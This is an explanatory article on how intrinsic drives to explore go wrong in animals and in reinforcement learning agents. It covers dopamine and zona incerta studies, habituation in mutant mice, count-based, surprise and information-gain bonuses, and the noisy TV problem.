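# What animal exploration failures suggest about miscalibrated intrinsic drives in trained agents

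## Drives to explore in animals and in trained agents

An intrinsic drive is a motive to seek something, such as novelty or information, for its own sake rather than for food, money or success at a task. Many animals behave as if they had such drives. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward, and rats that, with nothing to do, prefer the parts of a maze they have not yet seen. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, searches a new patch locally for about 15 minutes and then sets off in long, directed movements, which gains it both food and information about food. Engineers deliberately build something similar into artificial agents by giving them an exploration bonus during training, an extra reward for reaching new, surprising or informative situations. In both animals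 and agents, the attraction to novelty or information can displace useful behaviour.

### Why a learner gives up reward to find out more

*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* sets out the basic problem with two levers. One pays half the time, and the learner knows it. The other is new. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the new lever always pays and a 60% chance that it never does. With a single pull left, the old lever is the better choice, 0.5 expected rewards against 0.4. With ten pulls left, staying with the old lever earns 5 on average, while trying the new one first and then keeping the better of the two earns

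$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (9 \times 0.5) = 6.7.$$

On average, the learner gives up a tenth of a reward on the first pull and later gains many times that amount, but only because it has more pulls left.

Exploration does not always require giving up much reward. Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026), in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, give the example of someone reading restaurant reviews before ordering. In their experiment, two options produced shades of colour instead of points, and participants only had to report at the end which colour went with which option. An ideal sampler would always draw from the option it was less sure about. People did this too, but only after first drawing several times in a row from the same option, even though neither option offered a reward.

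The lever calculation was easy because the odds were given, which they are not in ordinary life. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that computer scientists have found no single method that is best in every environment. A standing attraction to the unfamiliar is a simple substitute for the calculation. Kidd and Hayden suggest that natural selection may have favoured information-seeking as a general policy. They describe an experiment consistent with this idea, in which people choosing among images for money preferred new images to familiar ones, although novelty did not affect the payoff. A shortcut like this can be right on average in the environment that shaped it but wrong in the one where the animal now lives.

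### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, or state, and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward over time. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

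$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

A corridor that contains nothing but leads to food has no reward and a high value.

The method struggles when rewards are rare, since an agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) tested 12 people in this situation. Participants looked for a goal image by clicking through a network of ten images, with four buttons at each and no sign of progress along the way. They took 118 actions on average to find it the first time, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A preference for rarely seen images explained their choices better than a preference for surprise or uncertainty did.

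An exploration bonus gives an artificial agent a comparable push. The standard form, which Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* *(2025)* both use, is a sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_{\text{bonus}}.$$

The agent is trained on the sum of the task reward, which represents what the designer wants done, and an exploration bonus multiplied by a weight, $\beta$. One simple bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Designers usually set $\beta$ by hand, and Nguyen and Nguyen report that performance depends heavily on the choice. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the sum, even if the gain comes from the bonus rather than the task. Whether the trained agent keeps seeking novelty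 after the bonus is removed is a separate question.

The brain has a signal that resembles the one many of these agents learn from. A reward prediction error is the difference between the value an agent gets and the value it expected,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s$ is the state it left and $s'$ the state it reached. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaques follow this pattern. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, tell the story, between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected one failed to arrive, and did not react to a reward the animal fully expected. Causal tests came later. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward, but they did learn about it when experimenters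 stimulated their dopamine neurons at the right moment. The theory is now under strain. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value at all, so it is unsafe to read every burst of dopamine as news about reward.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

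Researchers often use "novel" and "surprising" interchangeably, and Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that this has confused the interpretation of experiments. Novelty depends on memory, specifically how rarely the agent has met a situation before, while surprise depends on how improbable an observation was given what the agent expected. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a missing fridge. If your room-mate has sent it for repair without telling you, the empty corner is both novel and surprising, but if you knew it was going, the corner is only novel. An old friend who turns up unannounced is surprising but not novel.

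Novelty can be a simple count of visits, as in the bonus above. Xu and colleagues instead use the share of all observations so far that a state accounts for, which means that a neglected state grows more novel while the agent is elsewhere. For surprise the usual measure is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it then observed:

$$\text{surprise}(o) = -\log_2 P(o).$$

A certain event scores 0 bits, a one-in-two event 1 bit, and a one-in-eight event 3 bits.

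Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis $\theta$ about the world, and after the observation it holds a posterior. The gain is the distance between them, in the form that Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, use:

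$$\text{gain}(o) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid o) \, \log_2 \frac{P(\theta \mid o)}{P(\theta)}.$$

The terms in this field are easy to confuse. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18 definitions of surprise, including information gain, under the name "Bayesian surprise".

The measures give different results for a fair coin. Suppose a learner starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and heads and tails then come up equally often. If the next toss lands heads, its scores are as follows.

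| Tosses already seen | Surprise | Information gain | Count bonus for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.06 bits | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0.14 |

The coin stays as surprising as it was at the start, but by the hundredth toss an agent learns almost nothing from it. Elmoznino and colleagues prove the general relation behind the table: expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew everything about how the environment works. The information gain shrinks as the agent learns, but the randomness remains, so an agent rewarded for surprise can collect the bonus indefinitely. This causes the noisy TV problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck on randomness that never becomes predictable. People mostly avoid this problem. In an example from Barto and colleagues, a screen of white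 noise soon bores a viewer even though each frame is extremely improbable.

Whether a bonus for information gain runs out depends on what the agent is learning about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the agent earns a bonus for learning which face is up, every throw yields about 2.6 bits, so the agent can stay beside the die forever. A bonus for learning how the die is weighted does run out, because the agent eventually has nothing left to learn. But that kind of gain is hard to compute in a rich environment, where the agent would have to keep track of every way the environment might work. Designers therefore often reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve.

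### How a drive becomes miscalibrated

A drive is miscalibrated when its strength, target or timing makes an agent lose task value, or an animal lose fitness, in its current environment. The same drive may work well in another.

The easiest fault to see in the sum is a badly chosen bonus weight, $\beta$. Suppose an agent has 20 steps left. It can walk back through familiar rooms to an exit worth 1, or visit 20 new rooms that each carry a bonus of 1. Ignoring discounting and the small bonus for familiar rooms, the new rooms are worth 0.2 in total at $\beta = 0.01$, so the agent heads for the exit. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are worth 2, and the agent never leaves. Nguyen and Nguyen note that a badly weighted bonus can leave an agent worse at its task than one trained on task reward alone. Too little drive is also a problem, because the agent may never find the exit. Kidd and Hayden write that in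 people, a loss of curiosity is a symptom of depression, and an excess contributes to distractibility, as in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

An intrinsic drive can have the wrong target whatever its strength. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play continuously displays random digits and colours, which play the same role as the coin. They are generated by a rule the agent already knows and reveal nothing about the alarm. Skipping inspection is a real loss, because no finite period of silence can distinguish a late alarm from no alarm. Yet every policy that maximises a surprise bonus skips it,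 as does every policy that maximises a count bonus over 64 steps or more. These proofs cover only the policies that earn the most bonus, with no task reward, and an agent might well choose inspection by chance during training. But better optimisation would not cure the fault, because a perfect optimiser has it too. A bonus that sums information gain without discounting does avoid the fault, provided the number of possible worlds is finite.

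A drive with a sensible target and strength can still come at the wrong time. Exploration is most valuable early, when there is much to learn and a long time to use it. *CDE* *(2025)*, a method for training language models with a curiosity bonus, typically lowers the bonus weight as training goes on and caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward. The method in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* *(2026)* also lowers the weight, but only to a positive floor, so that the model keeps some reason to consult a textbook late in training. There is no settled schedule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* *(2026)* finds that earlier work on bonuses never fully addressed how the balance with task reward should change over training, and uses evolutionary search to look for a schedule.

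### Neophilia, perseveration and stimulus-bound responding

Three terms from the study of behaviour describe what an observer sees when the control of exploration fails.

Neophilia is attraction to new things. It is harmless or useful in moderation but becomes a failure when it persists despite doing harm. For example, a diner might find an excellent restaurant nearby and still eat somewhere new every night, even though most of the meals are bad.

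Perseveration is continuing a response after it has stopped being rewarded, as when someone who has lost their keys opens the same empty drawer for the fifth time.

Stimulus-bound responding is behaviour triggered by the presence of an object, whether or not the behaviour serves a current need or goal. For example, a guest who has just finished a large dinner eats peanuts because the bowl is on the table, but would not have crossed the room for them.

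None of these terms identifies a cause. The diner's drive may be too strong, or it may have been right for the first month in a new city and failed to fade. The person at the drawer may be too little inclined to look elsewhere, or may not be registering that the drawer is empty. An agent could behave like an animal for a different reason, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of a shared cause.

### What counts as an artificial counterpart

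An animal mechanism has a useful artificial counterpart only if it passes a test with three parts.

1. The same computation can be named in both. "Curiosity" is too loose to qualify. Reward prediction error does well here, because one equation describes both the update in the agent and, to a fair approximation, the firing of many dopamine neurons.
2. Removing the computation from the agent produces the failure seen in the animal. A general drop in performance is not enough, since almost any damage to an agent causes one. If animals without the mechanism perseverate, the agent should perseverate.
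3. Restoring it improves task performance. The score here has to be task reward. An agent can visit more states, or collect more bonus, and be no better at what its designer wanted.

An animal's interest in a new object may fade over a few minutes, and an agent's exploration bonus may shrink with each visit. The two curves may look alike on a graph, but the comparison first requires that the same quantity, such as a count of past encounters, drives both. An experimenter would then hold the agent's bonus constant, check whether the agent stays near new objects at the expense of its task, and let the bonus shrink again to see whether the task reward recovers.

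## How novelty attracts and how the attraction fades

An animal can be drawn to new things only if it remembers old ones. In monkeys, memory for objects depends heavily on the anterior ventral medial temporal cortex, an area low on the inner side of the temporal lobe. For the animal to look at or approach a new object, a signal that the object is new must also reach regions that control action. One route runs through the zona incerta, a small structure beneath the thalamus.

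### From object memory to movement

Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, traced this route by letting monkeys make new patterns appear. A familiar pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. On some trials, looking at it replaced it with a pattern the monkey had never seen. On control trials, looking at a different familiar pattern led only to another familiar one. The monkeys had learned through long training which patterns led to new ones. They got the same juice whatever they looked at, and the new patterns didn't help them earn more later. All four monkeys still looked sooner at the patterns that led to novelty, and preferred them when given a choice.

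Many zona incerta neurons fired more when a new pattern was available, before the monkey had moved its gaze. *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, the preprint of the same study by Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, reports that this activity built up towards the eye movement and was stronger when the target lay on the side opposite the recorded neuron. The neurons therefore both predicted novelty and carried information about where to look. Some neurons in the basal forebrain, another region that responds to novelty, reacted to the new patterns only once they were visible.

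To find the source of this prediction, the team recorded thousands of neurons in 17 other brain regions. Neurons in the temporal cortex also predicted novelty, and did so earlier than those in the zona incerta, but carried less information about where the target was. The two groups of neurons were directly connected. The likely sequence is that the temporal cortex identifies a pattern as a source of novelty, and the zona incerta turns this into a command to look at a particular place, probably through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls gaze.

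Recordings alone cannot show that the zona incerta causes the seeking, so the researchers also used a drug to silence it in two monkeys, one side of the brain at a time. The preference for novelty shrank only when the target was on the side opposite the silenced region. Drowsiness or boredom would have weakened the preference on both sides. Weak electrical stimulation of the zona incerta sped up eye movements towards the opposite side, while stimulation of neighbouring regions did not.

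In mice, the zona incerta affects exploration as well as gaze. When Ahmadlou and colleagues (2021) used light to activate its inhibitory neurons, the animals explored new objects and other mice more (reviewed by Wilt, Magnard and colleagues, 2025, in *Zona incerta*). Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, followed the signal to the cuneiform nucleus, a brainstem region that starts running and sets its speed. In recordings from five mice on a board with holes, the inhibitory zona incerta neurons became more active when a mouse reared up or dipped its head into a hole, and less active when it ran along the wall. Speed does not explain the difference, because the neurons were also more active when a mouse moved from hole to hole than when it ran along the wall equally fast.

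Stimulating these neurons reduced the firing of 7 of the 27 cells recorded in the cuneiform nucleus, and activating the connection between the zona incerta and the cuneiform nucleus made mice explore more. Silencing the cuneiform nucleus's excitatory cells directly also increased exploration, without changing running speed. The zona incerta therefore seems to promote exploration in mice partly by quieting cells that help drive escape. But the mice with silenced cuneiform cells also spent more time in bright and exposed places, as less anxious mice would, so the pathway may increase exploration by lowering caution as much as by raising curiosity.

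### A circuit partly separate from reward

Ogasawara and colleagues recorded during the task from dopamine neurons and from the lateral habenula, a region whose neurons respond to outcomes worse than expected and restrain dopamine neurons. Dopamine neurons fired at unexpected juice and fell silent at a signal that no juice was coming, and habenula neurons did the reverse. On average, neither group distinguished the patterns that led to novelty from those that did not, or the new patterns from the familiar ones. Both groups should have responded to novelty if the brain treats it as a kind of reward, as theorists had often assumed.

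Monkeys will also work for advance information about an uncertain reward. That task engaged dopamine and habenula neurons but did not produce comparable activity in the zona incerta. "Curiosity" may therefore cover at least two drives that use different brain circuits, one for unfamiliar objects and one for information about rewards, and a fault in one need not affect the other.

Because novelty seeking has its own circuit, it can also change in strength without any change in appetite for food. In the standard artificial agent, designers add the novelty bonus to the task reward before the agent learns from either, so a state's value of 3 could come from the task, novelty, or both. When the bonus later shrinks, the agent has to relearn the value. A designer can instead train separate value estimates for the task and the bonus, and combine them only when the agent chooses an action. Lowering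 the bonus weight then changes behaviour immediately. The drive can still be miscalibrated if the novelty estimate has too much weight.

The separation in the brain is only partial. Ogasawara and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons do respond to new objects when the animal has yet to learn what those objects are worth. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* reports that young mice sought novelty less, much as old mice do, when their midbrain dopamine neurons were temporarily suppressed. Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022) propose in *Seeking motivation and reward* that the vigour of exploration depends on a pathway that ends in dopamine neurons.

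These findings could fit together if the zona incerta helps to direct exploration while dopamine influences how much effort the animal puts into it. An eye movement takes almost no effort, so a task that measures gaze would reveal little of dopamine's contribution. No one has tested this directly by making monkeys work hard to see something new.

### Habituation

Habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. Kesner and colleagues describe rats that spend 30 minutes a day in a chamber 40 cm square. On the first day, the rats explore vigorously. Over the next several days, their exploration becomes briefer and weaker but never disappears, and a few hours away from the chamber revive it. Similarly, when a rat discovers that a lever turns on a light, it presses the lever repeatedly at first, although the light has never brought food, then loses interest as the light becomes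 predictable.

When Ogasawara and colleagues repeatedly showed monkeys the same new patterns, the neural signal in the zona incerta also faded as the patterns became familiar.

When the attraction fades, the animal is free to do something else, and its revival after an absence is useful because the chamber may have changed. But to habituate, the animal must remember what it has encountered and use that memory later. *Genetic dissection of medial habenula–interpeduncular nucleus pathway function in mice* compared 12 controls with 12 mice that had no working pathway from the medial habenula, which lies beside the lateral habenula but has different connections. Both groups moved about equally when they first entered a new place. The controls then moved less on each daily return, while the altered mice showed no significant decline. The difference was clear in the first five minutes of the second,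 third and fourth days.

On the first day, the altered mice responded normally to a new place, but their exploration did not fade later as it normally would. The researchers suggest that the mice had trouble acquiring or evaluating information about their surroundings. If so, the place may have stayed new to them, and their continued exploration would reflect a memory problem rather than an unusually strong drive.

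### Mice with too much dopamine

Mice can also fail to settle down when dopamine stays too long in the space between cells. Normally a protein called the dopamine transporter pulls it back into the neuron that released it. In *Hyperactivity and impaired response habituation in hyperdopaminergic mice*, Zhuang and colleagues (2001) bred mice with only 10% of the normal amount of transporter, which left more dopamine outside the cells. These mice were as active as any others in their home cages, but in a new environment they were overactive and their activity did not decline normally. A general tendency to move too much doesn't explain this, because it would have made them overactive at home as well.

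Later transporter mutants show a similar response to new places but are harder to interpret. Herborg, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Mouse model of atypical DAT deficiency syndrome uncovers dopamine dysfunction*, gave mice two mutations found in a patient with early parkinsonism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The mutations reduced dopamine uptake by about 75%. During two hours in a new arena, the mutants travelled more than three times as far as normal mice, and the gap widened over the session because only the normal mice settled down. In *Alpha-methyl-para-tyrosine and amphetamine ameliorate hyperactivity in a novel mouse model*, mice with another transporter mutation covered about 113 metres in 150 minutes, compared with 33 metres for normal mice.

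Distance is a poor measure of curiosity, though. Herborg and colleagues also monitored their mice in activity cages for eight and a half days, and the mutants were still more active than normal mice long after any novelty had worn off, so some of their running in the new arena must have had a cause other than curiosity. A raised maze with two walled and two open arms provides better evidence of exploration. The mutants travelled no further in it than normal mice, but they spent almost three times as long dipping their heads over the open edges.

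The amount of dopamine transporter that remains also matters. *Novelty seeking and stereotypic activation of behavior in mice* (Pogorelov, Rodriguiz and colleagues, 2005) compared mice with half the normal amount and mice with none. Mice with half had about twice the normal level of dopamine outside their cells. They were no more active than usual in an open arena, but they investigated objects more and explored new surroundings more freely. Mice with none had about five times the normal level and at first avoided new situations. As that fear wore off, they became overactive and repeated the same movements, which the researchers judged to be unrelated to exploration. Novelty seeking therefore did not rise steadily with dopamine. Measuring only the distance the mice travelled would have missed the extra exploration in the first group and counted repetitive movement as exploration in the second.

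A second brake on dopamine is the D2 autoreceptor, which dopamine neurons use to detect and reduce their own output. In *D2 autoreceptors gate vulnerability to cocaine use disorder*, mice with fewer of these receptors explored a new arena more than normal mice did, but did not differ significantly in the home cage. *Acute Depletion of D2 Receptors from the Rat Substantia Nigra* reports a more severe result in rats, which became overactive within two weeks of losing D2 receptors in a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. They stayed overactive after repeated visits to the same chamber and failed to settle down within a session. Mice bred without the autoreceptor are also overactive but do settle down within a session, so overactivity and failure to habituate are separate faults.

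The chemistry does not support describing all these animals as having a novelty bonus that never fades. In brain slices from the mutant mice of Herborg and colleagues, a pulse of stimulation released over 80% less dopamine than normal, even though the background level in the mutants was high. The receiving cells also had fewer dopamine receptors. Amphetamine reduced overactivity in these mice and in those of Zhuang and colleagues, but that does not show that the mice regained the ability to habituate. An experimenter would have to measure whether a treated mouse's interest in a particular object now declined over repeated encounters.

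### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

The closest artificial counterpart to habituation is the count-based bonus, which equals $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, where $\beta$ is the bonus's weight. The square root comes from statistics. When the agent estimates a state's reward by averaging the rewards it has received there, the typical error of that average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many visits halve both the error and the bonus, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimate is least reliable.

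Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the agent knows a place that gives a task reward of 0.5 per step. A new state appears that gives no task reward. For simplicity, assume that the agent compares only the next step's total reward and that the bonus for the known place has already worn off.

| Next visit to the new state | Bonus on offer | Known task reward | Higher payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 0.50 | New state |
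| 4th | 1.00 | 0.50 | New state |
| 9th | 0.67 | 0.50 | New state |
| 15th | 0.52 | 0.50 | New state |
| 16th | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 17th | 0.49 | 0.50 | Known place |

The new state stops competing at the 16th visit. By then the agent has spent 15 steps there and given up 7.5 in task reward. In general, with a known reward of $r$ per step, the bonus falls to the level of that reward at visit

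$$n = \left(\frac{\beta}{r}\right)^2.$$

Doubling the bonus weight therefore quadruples the number of visits. At $\beta = 4$, the agent would keep returning to the worthless state until the 64th visit and forgo 31.5 in task reward.

If the bonus did not fade, the new state would yield 2 on every visit and the agent would never return to the known place. Similarly, the mice without a working medial habenula pathway reacted normally at first but did not settle. However, the mice may have failed to remember the place, whereas an agent whose bonus doesn't decline still has an intact memory. An agent whose counter kept resetting to zero would be a better model of a memory fault.

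Fading limits how much task reward the agent loses to each worthless state, but not how many such states there are. With 100 of them, the agent in the example spends 1,500 steps and gives up 750 in task reward before it returns to the known place for good. With an endless supply, it never returns, because it can always earn a bonus of 2 by visiting a new one. The noisy TV can therefore trap an agent with a count-based bonus as well as one rewarded for surprise, if every frame counts as a new state.

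The monkeys in the gaze experiment also had a steady supply of new, worthless patterns, and they kept seeking them. They got the same juice whether or not they did, so the result gives little evidence about whether they would keep looking if each new pattern meant less juice, which is the choice the agent faces.

An agent also needs a rule for what counts as the same state. Video game screens almost never repeat exactly, so a literal counter would treat nearly every screen as new. If the rule groups screens too broadly, the agent ignores a locked door because it has already seen many doors. Instead of counting exact repeats, designers often estimate how familiar a screen is from its resemblance to earlier ones. Object memory similarly lets a monkey recognise a pattern despite small changes in what reaches its eyes. How well a count-based bonus fades depends on this grouping as much as on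 the formula.

Under the plain count, the bonus also doesn't recover with time away, whereas the rat's interest revives after a few hours. An agent that has visited a room 15 times will get a bonus of 0.5 on its next visit, however long it stays away. If the room now contains something valuable, the agent may never find out. One remedy is to let the count decay. If the count for the next visit were 16 and halved with every day of absence, it would fall to 4 after two days, and the bonus would rise back to 1, enough to draw the agent back. With a slower decay, the agent would lose less task reward to unnecessary visits in a stable environment but take longer to discover changes.

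### Does dopamine carry a bonus or a temporary push?

Before the zona incerta work, recordings had shown that some dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli even when no reward has followed them. This doesn't fit easily with the theory that these neurons signal errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine: generalization and bonuses*, Kakade and Dayan (2002) proposed that the neurons also carry signals that guide exploration, and distinguished two forms these signals could take.

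One is an exploration bonus of the kind just described. Novelty acts as a reward in its own right, so it changes which behaviour is worth most for as long as it lasts. The other is a shaping signal, which gives the agent an advance for approaching something new and takes it back when the agent leaves. Let $\phi(s)$ be a number that is high for novel states and zero for familiar ones. On moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives, in addition to the task reward,

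$$\gamma \phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards.

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a new object has $\phi = 2$, the agent gains $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ on approaching the object and loses 2 on leaving it one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is also worth 1.8, so the visit adds nothing. The same cancellation occurs along any path, because each state's $\phi$ is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Over an unlimited run, only the $\phi$ of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the agent does. The shaping signal therefore cannot change which policy is best. It can still influence exploration early in training, when the agent has received the gain from approaching but has not yet learned to expect the loss.

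Some of the recordings that Kakade and Dayan considered showed a burst of dopamine activity at a new stimulus followed by a dip, as would be expected if a bonus for novelty were given and then taken back. They suggested that dopamine neurons might carry both this kind of signal and a bonus that is not taken back.

The experiment of Ogasawara and colleagues bears on both accounts of novelty, as a reward and as a shaping signal. If novelty acts as a reward, a familiar pattern that reliably leads to novelty should excite dopamine neurons, just as a cue for juice does. If novelty produces a shaping signal, the familiar pattern should have no such effect, because the later gain and loss cancel, but the new pattern itself should still cause a burst. On average, neither pattern excited the recorded neurons. Neither account therefore fits these neurons in a task where novelty could not bring external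 reward, although dopamine neurons elsewhere in the midbrain might behave differently.

A simpler explanation for the cases in which dopamine neurons do respond is that a new object might be worth something. If one in four new objects has held a reward of 1, the next has an expected value of 0.25 before the animal knows anything else about it. A burst when the object appears would then be an ordinary prediction error about task reward, and it would disappear once the animal learned that the object was empty. In the gaze task, the monkeys had learned that new patterns never changed the juice reward, so the appearance of a new pattern gave no information about reward.

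For an agent's designer, the difference between a bonus and a shaping signal matters most when the attraction of novelty fails to fade. With a permanent exploration bonus of 2, the agent in the earlier example abandons its known reward of 0.5 for good. With a permanent $\phi$ of 2, it returns to the known reward once it has learned that any shaping reward it gains is later subtracted. But an agent that has learned this also has no further incentive to approach new things, even if most of its environment is still unexplored.

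## Telling learnable novelty from endless noise

A bonus that shrinks with each visit stops distracting an agent from its task only if situations repeat. Static on a television screen almost never repeats, and a feed of new pictures may not either. To ignore such sources, an agent has to tell whether its predictions fail because it hasn't learned enough or because there is nothing to learn.

### How a curious agent gets stuck

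One way to make an agent curious is to reward it for its own wrong predictions. The agent has a model $f$ that takes the current observation $x_t$ and the chosen action $a_t$ and predicts the next observation, usually in a compressed form $\phi$. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The error tends to be large where the agent has spent little time, so the bonus draws it to unfamiliar places. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it wasn't trained on the score. In Breakout, the agent earned points as a by-product of avoiding what it could already predict. Each time the ball knocked a brick out of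 the wall, it left a less familiar pattern, while running out of lives brought back the full wall.

Randomness breaks this link between error and learning. Take a single pixel that is either black (0) or white (1). In a new room the agent might guess 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. After a few visits it knows that the pixel is white, and the error drops to almost zero. On a screen of static, the pixel is black or white with equal probability at every step. The best guess remains 0.5 and the error remains 0.25, however long the agent watches. With a bonus weight of 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, watching forever is worth

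$$\frac{0.25}{1 - 0.99} = 25.$$

The agent would therefore pass up an exit that gave a task reward of 20 and ended the run, which is the simplest form of the noisy TV problem.

One defence is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent's actions can influence, which excludes background static. This fails if the agent can trigger the noise itself. Burda and colleagues tested this case by putting a television in a 3D maze and giving the agent an action that operated it. The television slowed learning drastically.

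Later that year, several of the same researchers tried to remove the randomness from the prediction problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction can fail. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may not have found the best version of the model. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore.

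In random network distillation, the agent no longer predicts the future. A neural network with fixed, random settings, $f$, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce the list. The bonus is the second network's error:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The numbers have no meaning, but the same picture always produces the same ones, so the error shrinks as the agent sees similar pictures. An agent rewarded for wrong forecasts could toss a coin forever. With random network distillation, it soon learns the numbers for heads and tails, and neither earns much of a bonus, even though the next toss is still unpredictable. The method worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

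*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the game screen with photographs from a large collection. Agents trained with random network distillation, which replaces a bonus for surprise with something closer to a bonus for novelty, got stuck on the photographs. The novelty of a coin flip soon wears off because there are only two outcomes, but the collection, like a television that can show thousands of pictures, was too large for its novelty to run out.

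### A random region that people kept visiting

White noise soon bores human viewers, so many researchers believed that people do not have this problem. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people with noise they could act on.

Participants clicked through a network of 61 images, three of which were goals. Each of the other 58 images had three buttons. Six images formed a path to the goals, two were traps whose only exit led back to the start, and the remaining 50 made up a random region. At the fourth image on the path, one button led to a randomly chosen image in this region. On every image in the region, two buttons led to another random image there, and the third led back to the path. This exit button was the same throughout the region, so participants could leave at any time once they had learned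 which one it was.

People had to reach a goal five times. They knew the goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the path would almost always end at the same one. The researchers randomly set how much that goal paid each person. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first success, people who had found the 2-franc goal had a reason to look for a better one, while those who had found the 4-franc goal did not.

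During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more of their time in the random region in the second half than in the first half. In the four later searches, people with smaller prizes took longer and spent a larger share of their steps in the random region. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from round to round. Some people who had already found 4 francs still visited the random region.

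Participants had not simply forgotten the way. When they drew a map of the network afterwards, at least 75% drew each link on the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The task also included one image from the random region, and 28% of participants linked it to the path at the right place. Half of these people had never made that transition, so they had apparently understood that the button could lead to any image in the region.

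The researchers then compared how well four learning algorithms predicted the clicks. Three had an exploration bonus, one for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain. The fourth had no bonus and explored only because its initial reward estimates were optimistic. The researchers fitted each algorithm to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the choices of the rest. The novelty algorithm did best in all three prize groups, and information gain came second overall. The novelty algorithm predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance.

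The three bonuses behave differently in the random region:

| Bonus | Formula | What happens in the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the share of observations so far that were of image $s$ | Stays high, because each image remains rare |
| Surprise | $-\log p(s' \mid s, a)$, where $s'$ follows action $a$ at image $s$ | Stays high, because the next image is random |
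| Information gain | $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{new}})$, the distance between the old and new estimates of where actions lead | Fades as the estimates settle |

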